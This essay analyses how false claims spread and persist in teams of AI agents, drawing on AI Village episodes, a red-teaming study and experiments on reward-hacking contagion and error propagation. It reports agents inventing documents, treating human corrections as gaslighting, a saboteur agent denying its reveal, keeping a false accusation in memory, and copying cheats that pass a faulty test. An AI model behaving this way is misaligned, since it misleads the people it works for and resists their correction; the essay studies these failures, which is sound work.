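Two 1992 economics papers independently set out a theory of how sensible people can follow each other into a mistake: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

Suppose diners choose one after another between two restaurants that look equally good. Each has a private hint about which is better, and the hint is right 80 per cent of the time, so it multiplies the odds by 4. Each diner can see where the earlier ones went but doesn't know their hints, and anyone who is undecided follows their own hint. The first diner follows her hint, and the second, whose hint agrees, goes to the same place. The third therefore sees odds of 16 to 1 in favour of that restaurant. A contrary hint would only reduce them to 4 to 1, so he goes there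 whatever his hint is. Everyone after him is in the same position, so their choices reveal nothing about their hints. About 6 per cent of such groups settle on the worse restaurant, even though most of their members may have had hints that favoured the better one.

Like the diners, the agents saw what others did but not why. But a diner in the theory reasons correctly. She knows that the people who joined after the second were following the crowd, so a queue of 50 makes her no more confident than a queue of two. Because the odds stay at 16 to 1, the cascade is fragile, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch stress that a small amount of new public information can overturn it. Evidence as strong as the two failed searches would reduce the odds to 0.64 to 1, and the next diner with a contrary hint would go elsewhere. The Village's belief survived days of failed searches, so simply following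 others can't fully explain it.

The theory also assumes that everyone starts with some information of their own, which the group loses when people stop acting on it. The other three agents apparently had none about the list. And diners in the theory don't change the food they are judging, whereas agents that search for a list can leave behind something that looks like one.

### Two agents, one signal

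Agents can also make the counting error when they are deliberately checking a claim. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with email, a memory and access to a group chat. The researchers were allowed to impersonate people, and some did so to try to win the agents' trust.

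Kozobarich describes an episode in which the agents correctly refused such a request but reasoned badly. Two of them relied on the same evidence of identity, which an attacker might have controlled, and then treated their agreement as a second check. She calls this circular verification.

Suppose two agents each read the name on an account and agree that it belongs to their owner. If an attacker has taken over the account, the name will mislead both of them. The second agent's check could catch a careless reading by the first, but not a stolen account. To catch that, the second agent would have to check another way, such as asking the owner by email.

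The agents' agreement was probably even weaker evidence than this suggests. Four of the six ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, and the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Agents conferring on the same server therefore ran the same model and were likely to interpret a doubtful signal the same way.

The agents reached the right answer here. Like the Village episodes, this one shows that their method could fail, but not how often it does.

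### Reading a correction as gaslighting

A person's denial is also evidence, and its weight depends on how much the agents trust the person. Suppose the group that miscounts still puts the odds that the list exists at 10 to 1 after two failed searches. A person then says "there is no list," and the agents think this person is nine times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false. The odds fall to about even. If the agents think the person would say the same thing either way, the odds don't change.

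In June 2025, the agents had some reason to distrust visitors. According to AI Village, some visitors asked them to send emails about budgies, look at pictures of cats or follow something called the Liberation protocol. The agents had no reliable way to tell which visitors knew the facts.

Agents sometimes even treated a correction as an attack. Kozobarich reports that Village agents once invented a document, spent a day searching for it, and interpreted people's statements that it did not exist as gaslighting, an attempt to make them doubt their own memory. The agents had logs of the search and of their discussions about whether the document was real, but these logs were not evidence that it existed.

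In a history of the Village, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, later called the episode a "formative moment" in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

Kozobarich doesn't name the document, so it is unclear whether it was the 93-person list. The invented file, the long search and the repeated denials all match, but the agents searched for the list for four days, not one, and eventually accepted that it had never existed. If the two episodes are the same, the history leaves out the agents' change of mind. Its author was not in the Village in June 2025 and would have had to rely on other agents' records. An agent that read the history now would conclude that its predecessors had been right to distrust the staff, which could make the next correction harder.

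The loan affair shows how agents can make whatever people do fit a suspicion. The prediction market charged at least 10 mana for each message, so everyone who wrote to Opus 4.6 about the loan also sent it money. During the affair, the agents counted these messages as part of the pressure campaign. Their draft article, as floomf2653 points out, described the same payments as a community's spontaneous effort to restore Opus 4.6's balance after the theft. Neither interpretation gave the agents a reason to repay the loan, as the senders had asked.

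### Denials that defeated accurate records

Accurate records don't always help either. One day in the sabotage game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rolled a one and then mentioned in a routine progress update that it was a saboteur. Opus 4.5 noticed immediately, but Sonnet denied having revealed anything. When Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

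Kozobarich reports that the other agents then began to doubt the evidence. Some couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information", although it had been right. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its own records.

The rules of the game made Sonnet's excuse more plausible. Tekofsky had told each agent to write its role in its private memory, so a note saying that Sonnet was a saboteur should have existed there. She had also forbidden the agents to look for saboteurs on the Village's website, which showed viewers who they were and was the most convenient independent record. A saboteur was also supposed to hide its role, so Sonnet's denial may have been a move in the game rather than an honest mistake.

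The same two agents had a similar disagreement in November 2025, when no game was under way. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of a confusing day in the Village, describes how Opus 4.5 reported replying to a reader's comment about the gullibility of AI. Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment, didn't find it on any of its own posts, and said it did not seem to exist. Sonnet 4.5 called this the fourth time that day that an agent had reported something that never happened. Opus 4.5 then posted an "important self-concern" in the chat.

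The comment was real, and Opus 4.5 had answered it on 27 November. It was apparently on Opus 4.5's blog, not Sonnet 4.5's, so Sonnet had searched in the wrong place and its failure to find the comment was not evidence against it. But Opus 4.5 took a colleague's confident report as a reason to doubt its own accurate record, as it did four months later in the game.

The agents searching for the document trusted their logs too much, but Opus 4.5 twice trusted an accurate record too little, so it is unlikely that agents simply believe whatever their records contain. In both cases, the agents didn't consider carefully enough what the record could prove.

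### A vote that stood

In another episode from the game, the agent that ran in Claude Code had a technical failure, and the others voted it out on suspicion of sabotage. The next day, one of the Village's administrators explained that the failure had been real. According to Kozobarich, the agents acknowledged this but decided to let their vote stand. One of them later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

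The decision may have mattered little, because the exclusion lasted only for the day and Claude Code could already return by the time the administrator spoke. The agents may also have meant that the vote was reasonable given what they knew at the time. But the memory entry was false, and the agent that wrote it already had the administrator's explanation. Anyone who relied on the entry later would find an accusation of dishonesty and no sign that Claude Code had been cleared.

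A correction in the chat doesn't change what is already in the agents' notes. Each agent has to accept the correction, record it, and delete or amend the old entry. If each of four agents had an 80 per cent chance of doing all this, independently of the others, the chance that all four did would be 41 per cent. An agent that kept the old entry could raise the claim again in a later session.

### Corrections that worked

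Some false beliefs in the Village ended quickly. In February 2026 the agents were writing a handbook together and wanted to publish it with GitHub Pages, a service that turns a code repository into a website. They believed only their GitHub organisation's administrators could switch it on. According to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a collection of news reports written by one of the agents, Binksmith explained that whoever had created a repository could do it. Opus 4.6 tried this at once, and the handbook went online.

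This correction was about what the agents could do, and one successful attempt proved it. An agent can't prove in the same way that a list doesn't exist, because it can only search again and fail to find the list.

Opus 4.6 then spent several hours removing the false belief from 18 of the handbook's files. The glossary included it, and the chapter on handling crises listed it as an ongoing problem. Opus 4.6 had accepted the correction within moments, so most of the work was fixing the documents that the agents had based on the mistake.

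A false claim by o3 ended even sooner. In late June 2025, a week after the event in the park, a visitor was promoting a scheme for organising the agents' work. o3 said that the team had been tracking measurements of this kind since March and had improved its speed by 18 per cent. According to AI Digest's model-written timeline, o3 admitted when questioned that the document existed only in its private drafts. Opus and Sonnet said they had never seen it.

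Several things made this claim easier to refute than the contact list. o3 said that the whole team had done the tracking. Opus and Sonnet would therefore have known about it, so their denials were strong evidence. The Village had not yet opened in March. The challenge also came before anybody had created a file or started a search, so there were no traces to explain.

Binksmith's message of 13 June about the lost responses also explained how the belief had got into the agents' notes, which gave it an advantage over a flat denial. An agent that is told only "there is no list" still has to account for several notes that mention one. If it also learns that all the notes come from one invention, it no longer needs a list to explain them.

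### Does correction get harder with time?

The handbook suggests that a false belief becomes harder to correct as more work depends on it. Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia and tried to measure it. They planted an error in a team of agents with roles such as architect and quality engineer, let it spread, and intervened at step 2, 4 or 6. Their measure, "accumulated polluted rounds", is the amount of erroneous material the team had produced before the intervention.

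| Step at which the correction came | Agent that received it | Polluted rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| 4 | Quality engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

These figures show how much error had built up, not how strongly the team resisted correction. The count stops when the correction arrives, so nothing the agents do afterwards can affect it. A team that dropped the error as soon as it was corrected at step 6 would score 3.9, the same as a team that never dropped it. An error that keeps spreading will always produce more polluted rounds by step 6 than by step 2, even if it is equally easy to correct at both steps.

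The growth also slowed, from 1.9 rounds between steps 2 and 4 to 1.0 between steps 4 and 6. Because the correction at step 4 went to a different role, even data on how the agents responded couldn't have separated the effect of timing from the effect of who received it. Xie and colleagues' mathematical model of spreading errors doesn't include growing resistance either, since its recovery rate is fixed for the whole run.

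It is plausible that teams resist late corrections more than early ones, but Xie and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this. To test it, an experimenter would have to give the same correction to the same agent at different times and measure how many teams recovered, and how quickly. It would also help to vary the amount of work built on the error while keeping the time constant.

### Copying work that carries a "rejected" label

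An experiment on cheating gives more direct evidence of what agents do after a correction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Vaid instructed them not to tailor code to the test, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task properly. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated.

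Agents in teams could also open a file that showed their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Vaid put a cheat from an earlier run into this file and varied only its recorded outcome. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, but most also copied it when it was labelled as rejected. Copying fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent when the record showed the cheat as accepted, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate.

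A more credible rejection worked better but did not stop all the cheating. When an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels, it approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34 per cent) cheated.

A rejected cheat remains useful because it shows how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The agents could also run the tests themselves, so one that tried the rejected code would have seen it pass. The solution was labeled unacceptable, but it remained in the record, where the agents could still read it. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

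In another comparison from the experiment, an honest agent warned the others in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade cheating. After this warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82 per cent when it showed the cheat as accepted. This comes closer to measuring resistance than a count of polluted rounds, because it records what agents did after a warning. But the difference comes from apparent official approval, not the passage of time, and agents copy an accepted cheat more often even without a warning.

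In Vaid's experiment, repeating the warning helped when the record had no labels. With one cheat in view and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Visitors who repeatedly told the Village agents that there was no list had much less success. However, they were strangers in an open chat, while the warnings in Vaid's experiment came from a teammate.

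Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The experiment parallels the Village case but isn't another example of it, because copying a cheat doesn't require a false belief. An agent can use a solution it knows breaks the rules, whereas the agents that searched for the contact list seem to have thought it was real.

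A false belief also survives in notes more easily than a tendency to cheat. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect disappeared. Notes about one programming problem may contain little that encourages cheating on the next. But a single line saying that a contact list exists is enough to restart the search for it.

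## Does a false claim grow or fade as it passes between agents?

Experiments have produced both results. In some, one planted error reached every agent in the group within a few steps. In others, false statements became rarer as each agent rewrote the previous one's answer. Much depends on who reads whom, how the claim is worded and whether the reader has anything to compare it with.

### A model of spread

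Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim with mathematics from epidemiology. At any time, an agent either has adopted the claim or has not. The probability that agent i has adopted it by round t is sᵢ(t), and the coverage, S(t), is the average of these probabilities over all agents. They define a false consensus as coverage that stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds.

Two rates determine how the coverage changes. The first, β, is the chance that one agent's output convinces an agent that reads it. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round because it forgets it, corrects itself or checks. The update equation is:

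sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The term (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it. The rest covers an agent that did not hold the claim and now adopts it. The symbol Π multiplies the chances that each colleague j that the agent reads fails to convince it. Suppose β is 0.2 and an agent reads three colleagues who have all adopted the claim. The chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, so the agent has a 49 per cent chance of adopting the claim.

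While few agents believe the claim, their influences roughly add up, and the equation simplifies to:

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

Here I is the identity matrix, and A is a matrix with a row and a column for each agent. An entry of A is 1 if the row's agent reads the column's agent and 0 otherwise. In the long run, each round multiplies belief by 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The claim therefore grows if βρ(A) is greater than δ.

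The spectral radius measures how strongly a reading pattern multiplies a message. In a mesh of four agents, each agent reads the other three, so the radius is 3. In a two-way star of four, the hub reads three workers and each worker reads only the hub. A message multiplies by 3 over two rounds, so the radius is √3, or about 1.73. In a one-way chain, messages stop at the last agent, so the radius is 0. The comparison below shows all three patterns with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5.

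| Pattern | Spectral radius | β × radius | Change per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 3 | 0.6 | × 1.10 | Grows |
| Two-way star | 1.73 | 0.35 | × 0.85 | Fades |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | × 0.50 | Fades |

"Grows" here means only that a small amount of belief does not die out. If one agent in this mesh starts with the claim, coverage begins at 25 per cent. The full equation then gives 27.5 per cent after one round and about 14 per cent in the long run, because agents drop the claim too often for it to take over. If δ were 0.025 instead of 0.5, coverage in the same mesh would settle at about 95 per cent.

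### Why chains fill up anyway

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the claim reached nearly every agent in one-way chains, even though this condition implies that a claim can't grow there, however persuasive it is. The condition tests for feedback, as when one agent convinces a second and the second's output later convinces the first again. In a one-way chain, nothing comes back to convince an agent again after it drops the claim. But if agents hardly ever drop it, the claim has to cross each link only once to spread through the chain.

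In many pipelines, each agent also writes only once, so it can't revise its answer in a later round. Suppose each agent reads only the one before it and adopts its claim with a probability of 0.92. Average coverage in a chain of four is then (1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³) / 4, or about 89 per cent, although the spectral radius is still 0.

Xie and colleagues obtained the β of 0.92 by fitting their model to a chain. They gave one agent in a group of five a random code word and counted another agent as infected if its output contained the word. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each reading pattern. The fitted recovery rates were between 0 and 0.025, which would explain why claims spread to every agent in a chain. But an agent has no reason to reject a meaningless code word, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents drop a false claim.

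The model's curves matched the data closely, but this is weak support for the model because Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ separately for each pattern, to only four data points. Their β was 0.37 for the mesh and 0.92 for the chain, so the chain's results could not have predicted the mesh's. They describe the growth condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not as a calibrated measure of risk.

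### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted their outdated notice about a data source in teams of three or four agents, built with six common software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent had adopted the claim by the end of every run. In the sixth, a LangChain pipeline, an average of 89.2 per cent of agents adopted it, and the share varied widely between runs. The claim spread even in teams that included a reviewer or a quality engineer.

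The reading pattern affected how fast the claim spread. In the chains (LangChain and MetaGPT), coverage rose one agent at a time. In the stars (LangGraph and CrewAI), coverage jumped once the hub adopted the claim and passed it to the workers. In the meshes (AutoGen and Camel), where all the agents read the same conversation, the claim reached nearly all of them before the third step. Since almost every team ended at 100 per cent coverage, the experiment can't show which pattern best limits the spread of a false claim.

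Where the claim started mattered much more in the two star frameworks. In LangGraph, the infection rate was 100 per cent when the claim started at the hub and 9.7 per cent when it started with a worker. In CrewAI, the rates were 100 and 15.9 per cent. A LangGraph supervisor chooses which worker acts next and handles the results, so a worker's error reaches the others only if the supervisor passes it on.

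The model alone doesn't explain a gap this large. In a star of four agents, its early-growth approximation gives a claim at the hub only about 1.7 times the weight of a claim at a worker. If the infection rate counts agents, one infected worker among the four would already make the rate 25 per cent, so in many runs even the worker that received the claim apparently did not use it, perhaps because the supervisor never called on that worker.

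The experiment may overstate how readily agents accept a false claim, for two reasons. First, Xie and colleagues put the notice in an agent's system-level instructions, where a developer defines the model's role. An agent that acts on the notice is therefore following instructions, and the other agents then receive the claim from an agent that treats it as settled. Second, the software counted infections by searching for a marker in the text. It excluded explicit rebuttals, but it could still count an agent that repeated the claim without relying on it.

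When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it mostly failed to spread. They tested the same six frameworks on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge tasks. The claim reached the final product in fewer than 12 per cent of runs for every combination of framework and task except MetaGPT with mathematics, where it did so in 46.7 per cent.

The false claim reached the final product far more often than a plain claim when it was presented as company policy, as something an administrator had verified, or as an urgent security fix. These versions reached the final product in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five frameworks, and in 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI. The reading patterns had not changed, so in the model's terms the wording must have raised β or lowered δ. o3's instruction to look up the contact list was closer to these versions than to a plain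 claim.

### A wrong figure in a financial report

A claim can also change form as agents work with it, which makes it harder to recognise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, followed 346 planted errors through a pipeline of four agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each later agent received only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

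Singh and Pawar altered two or three figures per question in the researcher agent's output, changing amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of sales as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3 per cent increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the reasoning. Singh and Pawar call the error's four successive states raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible.

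Singh and Pawar report three "escape rates" for the handoffs between these states: 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent. Their product is 10.6 per cent. They also report that 23.7 per cent of the errors survived undetected, but that figure comes from a different experiment and measures something different.

| Share of errors | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10.6% | Predicted survival when software checks the figures at every handoff |
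| 16.2% | Measured survival with those checks |
| 23.7% | Errors that neither of two detectors found in the final report, in a pipeline without checks |
| 60.7% | Errors still present in the final report, in another pipeline without checks |

An escape rate is the share of errors that a number-matching program missed at one handoff. It measures how well the program catches errors, so multiplying the three rates can't predict what happens in a pipeline without such a program. The 23.7 per cent comes from a pipeline of GPT-4o-mini agents. Singh and Pawar checked the final report for each of 346 errors, using the same kind of number matching and also GPT-4o, which had no access to the correct figures. Neither method found 82 of the errors, some of which may have been missed because the writer had left the figure out.

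The prediction of 10.6 per cent was also too low for the pipeline it was meant to describe. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and changes in how agents wrote the numbers, but a simpler explanation is that the checks tended to miss the same errors. Multiplying the rates assumes that each later check catches its usual share of the errors that earlier checks missed. The check at the first handoff caught 75.4 per cent of the errors, and all three together caught only 76.9 per cent, so the later two missed about 94 per cent of the errors that got past the first.

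By this count, 23.1 per cent of the errors escaped every check. The measured survival rate was lower, at 16.2 per cent, so some errors must have disappeared without any check catching them.

In the pipeline without checks, the planted figures were present in 96.8 per cent of cases at the start, 92.2 per cent after the analyst, 65.9 per cent after the writer and 60.7 per cent at the end. Most of the loss came when the writer condensed the material, so the figures were more likely omitted than corrected. Counting them can also miss part of an error's effect, because a report that leaves out the $71.2 billion may still contain the 8.3 per cent increase that the analyst calculated from it.

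### Mistakes that faded

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found a clearer decline. They had chains of two or three agents write about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers. In the 250 three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

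The score combines similarity to a set of reference facts with a language model's judgement. The formula gives even a fully supported statement a score above zero, so a score of 0.422 does not mean that 42 per cent of the statements were false. The factual accuracy of the same answers fell from 0.789 at the start of the chain to 0.769 at the end, so the agents removed doubtful statements but also lost some true ones.

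Individual claims sometimes faded and sometimes grew as they passed from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35.2 per cent of the claims that the researchers tracked, weakened 19.4 per cent and deleted 11.4 per cent. They left 21.3 per cent unchanged, made 7.3 per cent worse, and introduced errors into 3.8 per cent by "correcting" something that had been right. A single agent scored 0.792 for accuracy, slightly higher than the three-agent chain, even though the single agent's hallucination score was much higher.

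Part of the decline probably came from a change of model. Jamshidi and colleagues report an average score for GPT-5.3 that matches the average for all first agents to six decimal places. Llama 3 70B's average likewise matches the third agents' average. The main experiment therefore seems to have always used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama last. A chain whose last model makes fewer unsupported statements will improve even if that model ignores the earlier agents' output.

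A separate comparison, which varied the order in which agents answered, suggests that reading earlier answers did help. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last (lower is better). This improvement of 0.08 to 0.09 is a little over half of the total fall in the main experiment.

Jamshidi and colleagues describe chains with planted errors in their set-up but report no results for them, so the tests that would be most useful for comparison are missing. Their evidence therefore concerns mistakes the models made themselves, on subjects all three models knew from training.

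### Planted errors in a quiz

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), a later paper by the same first author, does report results for planted errors. Six agents, running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, discussed 1,317 quiz questions for five rounds. When no errors were planted, the share of false claims stayed at 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. When one agent put false claims into the discussion in the first round, the share rose from 8.2 per cent in that round to 14.6 per cent in the fifth.

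Between the first and second rounds, the rate at which agents adopted false claims fell from 18.3 to 15.0 per cent, but the total share of false claims rose. Besides spreading, the planted claims may have led agents to make new mistakes.

Jamshidi also compared reading patterns under attack. The measure was an amplification factor, the amount of hallucination in the last round divided by the amount in the first, so a value above 1 means growth. The factor was 1.18 in a ring, 1.37 when all agents read each other and 1.45 in a "scale-free" network, where a few agents have many connections. In another comparison, it rose from 1.18 with three agents to 1.61 with twelve. These results agree with Xie and colleagues' model, in which denser connections and influential hubs help a claim spread.

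The exact sizes of these effects are less reliable because the paper's figures conflict. Jamshidi gives an amplification factor of 1.28 for the runs with one compromised agent, but a rise from 8.2 to 14.6 per cent is a factor of 1.78. For undisturbed groups, the factor is 0.94 in one place and 1.00 in another. The ring's "reproduction number", which estimates how many further false claims each false claim produces, is 0.86. A value below 1 should mean that false claims are dying out, yet the ring's amplification factor shows growth.

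### More connections also carry more evidence

A dense network exposes more agents to a false claim, but it also gives them more ways to get correct information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this second effect in more than 29,000 runs of multi-agent systems. They dropped, delayed, duplicated or damaged messages between agents on 100 tasks and checked whether the team still succeeded. They did not test invented files or budgets, but the messages carried requests, tool results and evidence about the task, which the receiving agent can't know from training.

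Flat teams succeeded in 53.0 per cent of runs with such faults, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical ones. Nearly all of the difference came from runs in which results or evidence did not reach an agent that had to verify them or make a decision. In those runs, the flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When the fault affected an earlier request or tool result, success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

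Zhou and colleagues explain that the flat teams did better mainly when the deciding agent could get the same evidence by another path. In matched comparisons, changing to a flat structure rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, whereas changing to a stronger model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

Agents often failed to notice when a message was missing content. About a fifth of the failures with complete records produced no immediate sign of trouble, but the share rose to 76.2 per cent when part of a message's content was missing. For example, a verifier could approve a result even though the well-formed message it received lacked the evidence it needed.

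Names such as "flat" and "hierarchical" are a poor guide to which systems are safe. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports the opposite ranking for hierarchies. Introducing mistakes into agents' responses reduced performance by 5.5 per cent in a hierarchical structure, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in two others. In that hierarchy, one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also plants faults to test reliability, and its classification includes faults beyond those in messages.

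These results are consistent with the finding that meshes spread errors fastest. An extra connection helps if it leads to an agent that has seen the evidence, but does harm if it leads to one that has only heard the claim.

### Can the reader check the claim?

One hypothesis that would reconcile most of these studies is that a claim fades if agents can check it against their own knowledge, and persists if it concerns files, figures or other facts that they can't know from training. The contrast between photosynthesis and company accounts fits this well. If what happens to a claim at one handoff in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains does not affect what happens at the next, about 8 per cent of claims would be kept or made worse at both. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline without checks, 60.7 per cent of the wrong figures remained after three handoffs.

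The 8 per cent figure is probably too low, because if one agent fails to correct a claim, the next is likely to miss it too. But even a figure several times as high would leave a large gap.

Other results show that agents' ability to check a false claim is not enough to stop it and is not always necessary. Jamshidi's groups worked on quiz questions, which models can answer from their own knowledge, yet planted errors still grew. In the Mandela study by Xu and colleagues, agents gave up correct answers they had just reached on their own. Most of Xie and colleagues' plain claims, such as a changed data source or task requirement, did not spread, even though readers could not easily check them from memory.

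To catch a false claim, an agent also has to use what it knows. When Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious figures in the researcher's output, it flagged 72.0 per cent of the planted errors without seeing the filings. The best of five models flagged 87.0 per cent. Altered dollar amounts were harder to spot than altered percentages, which were often implausible. A strong model could have questioned many of the errors, although one told to look for problems may also flag correct figures. But the agents in the pipeline had other tasks, and the reviewer's was only to check the report for internal consistency.

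The studies also differ in what the agents could read. Each of Jamshidi and colleagues' agents received the original prompt, so it could work out its own answer and compare it with the earlier ones. Singh and Pawar's analyst, writer and reviewer received only the previous agent's text. Although they could not have known the figures from training, they might have corrected many of them if they had received the filings. Zhou and colleagues' results support this, because their flat teams recovered when the evidence was available by another path.

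The origin of the error may also matter. When one model makes a mistake, a different model answering the same question often won't make the same one, so the mistake tends to disappear as the answer passes along. But experimenters choose planted errors to be plausible and sometimes present them with authority. The two studies that found the least growth, Jamshidi and colleagues' chains and Jamshidi's undisturbed groups, both examined errors the models made themselves. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups in which some members send wrong messages, and found groups of language-model agents more reliable than groups of traditional software agents across several network patterns.

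A narrower version of the hypothesis fits better. A false claim tends to fade when the reader works out the answer again or checks independent evidence, and tends to persist when the reader has only the claim to work from. Authority can override what the reader already knows, and a claim without authority may fail even when nobody can check it. The contact list fits this account. The agents' notes kept the claim from one day to the next, which would correspond to a low δ in Xie and colleagues' model.

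This explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in their models, tasks, network patterns and measures, so any of those differences could be responsible. A direct test would give the same group two equally plausible false claims, one about general knowledge and one about a shared folder. It would vary whether the readers could open the folder, whether the claim came as a remark or an instruction, and whether an experimenter planted it or an agent made it up. It would also need to track each claim separately, because a group's average score can improve while one false claim reaches everyone.

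## Can agents be made to check that a thing exists before acting on it?

Software can force a check between one agent's claim and the next agent's action, and in experiments this has kept most planted errors out of the final product. A grounding check tests a claim against something other than agents' statements, for example by opening a file or querying a service. How much it establishes depends on the question it is meant to answer. The Village agents spent days checking where their contact list was, assuming that it existed.

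### Four checks on one contact list

Suppose an agent reads o3's instruction to look up the list of 93 contacts. The simplest check is to search the shared drive for a file of that name. This would have worked only until Sonnet created its empty "export" file, which the search would have returned as a match.

Opening the file and counting the rows is a better check, because the claim implies how many rows there should be. Sonnet's file had none, although a damaged export could also explain that.

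The agent could also compare the claim with a record that agents don't write. The sign-up form kept its own count of responses, which was eight when Opus finally opened it. That count shows that the 93 people didn't all sign up through the form, but it doesn't rule out a list from somewhere else.

The most informative check is to trace the claim to its first mention and find out what evidence the agent had for it. If o3 had opened a file or received a search result before it mentioned the list, its action log would include that step.

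| Check | Before Sonnet's file | After Sonnet's file | After Opus "rebuilt" the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a file of that name? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it contain 93 contacts? | No file | No, it is empty | No, only the agents and the help desk |
| Does the form show 93 responses? | No | No | No |
| Did the first mention rest on a file or tool result? | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |

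Agents can create a file by acting on the claim that it exists, but they can't change what o3 had seen before it wrote its message, so only the answer to the first question changes. An existence check is therefore reliable only before anyone has acted on the claim. Later checks must also cover the contents and the provenance. The Village agents could not have traced the claim on their own because they had no access to each other's action logs. They could have asked o3, but it might have invented an answer, as it did with the file hashes.

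An agent also has to check in the right place. Sonnet 4.5 searched only its own posts for the reader's comment about AI gullibility. According to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, Opus 4.5 soon realised that the comment would be on Opus's own post. If Opus's reply existed, it had to be there, so not finding it would have been evidence that it didn't exist.

### Structured documents and clarifying questions

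Early multi-agent frameworks tried to make handoffs more reliable without checking claims against the world. MetaGPT (2023) gives agents procedures modelled on those of human teams and has them exchange structured documents, such as requirements and designs, instead of chatting freely. In ChatDev (2023), an agent can ask for missing details before it answers.

Both methods help when the sender has left out information it has, but they do much less when the sender invented the information. An agent that makes up a contact list can also make up an entry for a "source" field, and a clarifying question may only produce more invented detail. The outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted spread to every agent in their MetaGPT team.

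A structured document could still make a check easier, because software can find a file name in a labelled field more reliably than in a paragraph. Singh and Pawar suggest that passing data in fixed fields, with citations, might stop errors from going unnoticed in prose, but they didn't test this.

### Checking at each handoff or at the end

Singh and Pawar tested where in a pipeline to put the checks. They placed a program, called a gate, after each agent in their pipeline for financial reports. The gate compared the numbers in the agent's text with reference values and allowed differences of up to 2 per cent. When it found a wrong figure, it attached a correction for the next agent. They compared this setup with a pipeline that had no checks and one that ran the same program only on the finished report.

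| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a team verifies at all. But no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it detected. The check therefore couldn't change the report, and its gain of 2.3 percentage points is probably chance variation between runs. This means the comparison combines the effect of checking early with the effect of being able to correct errors at all. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back to the writer.

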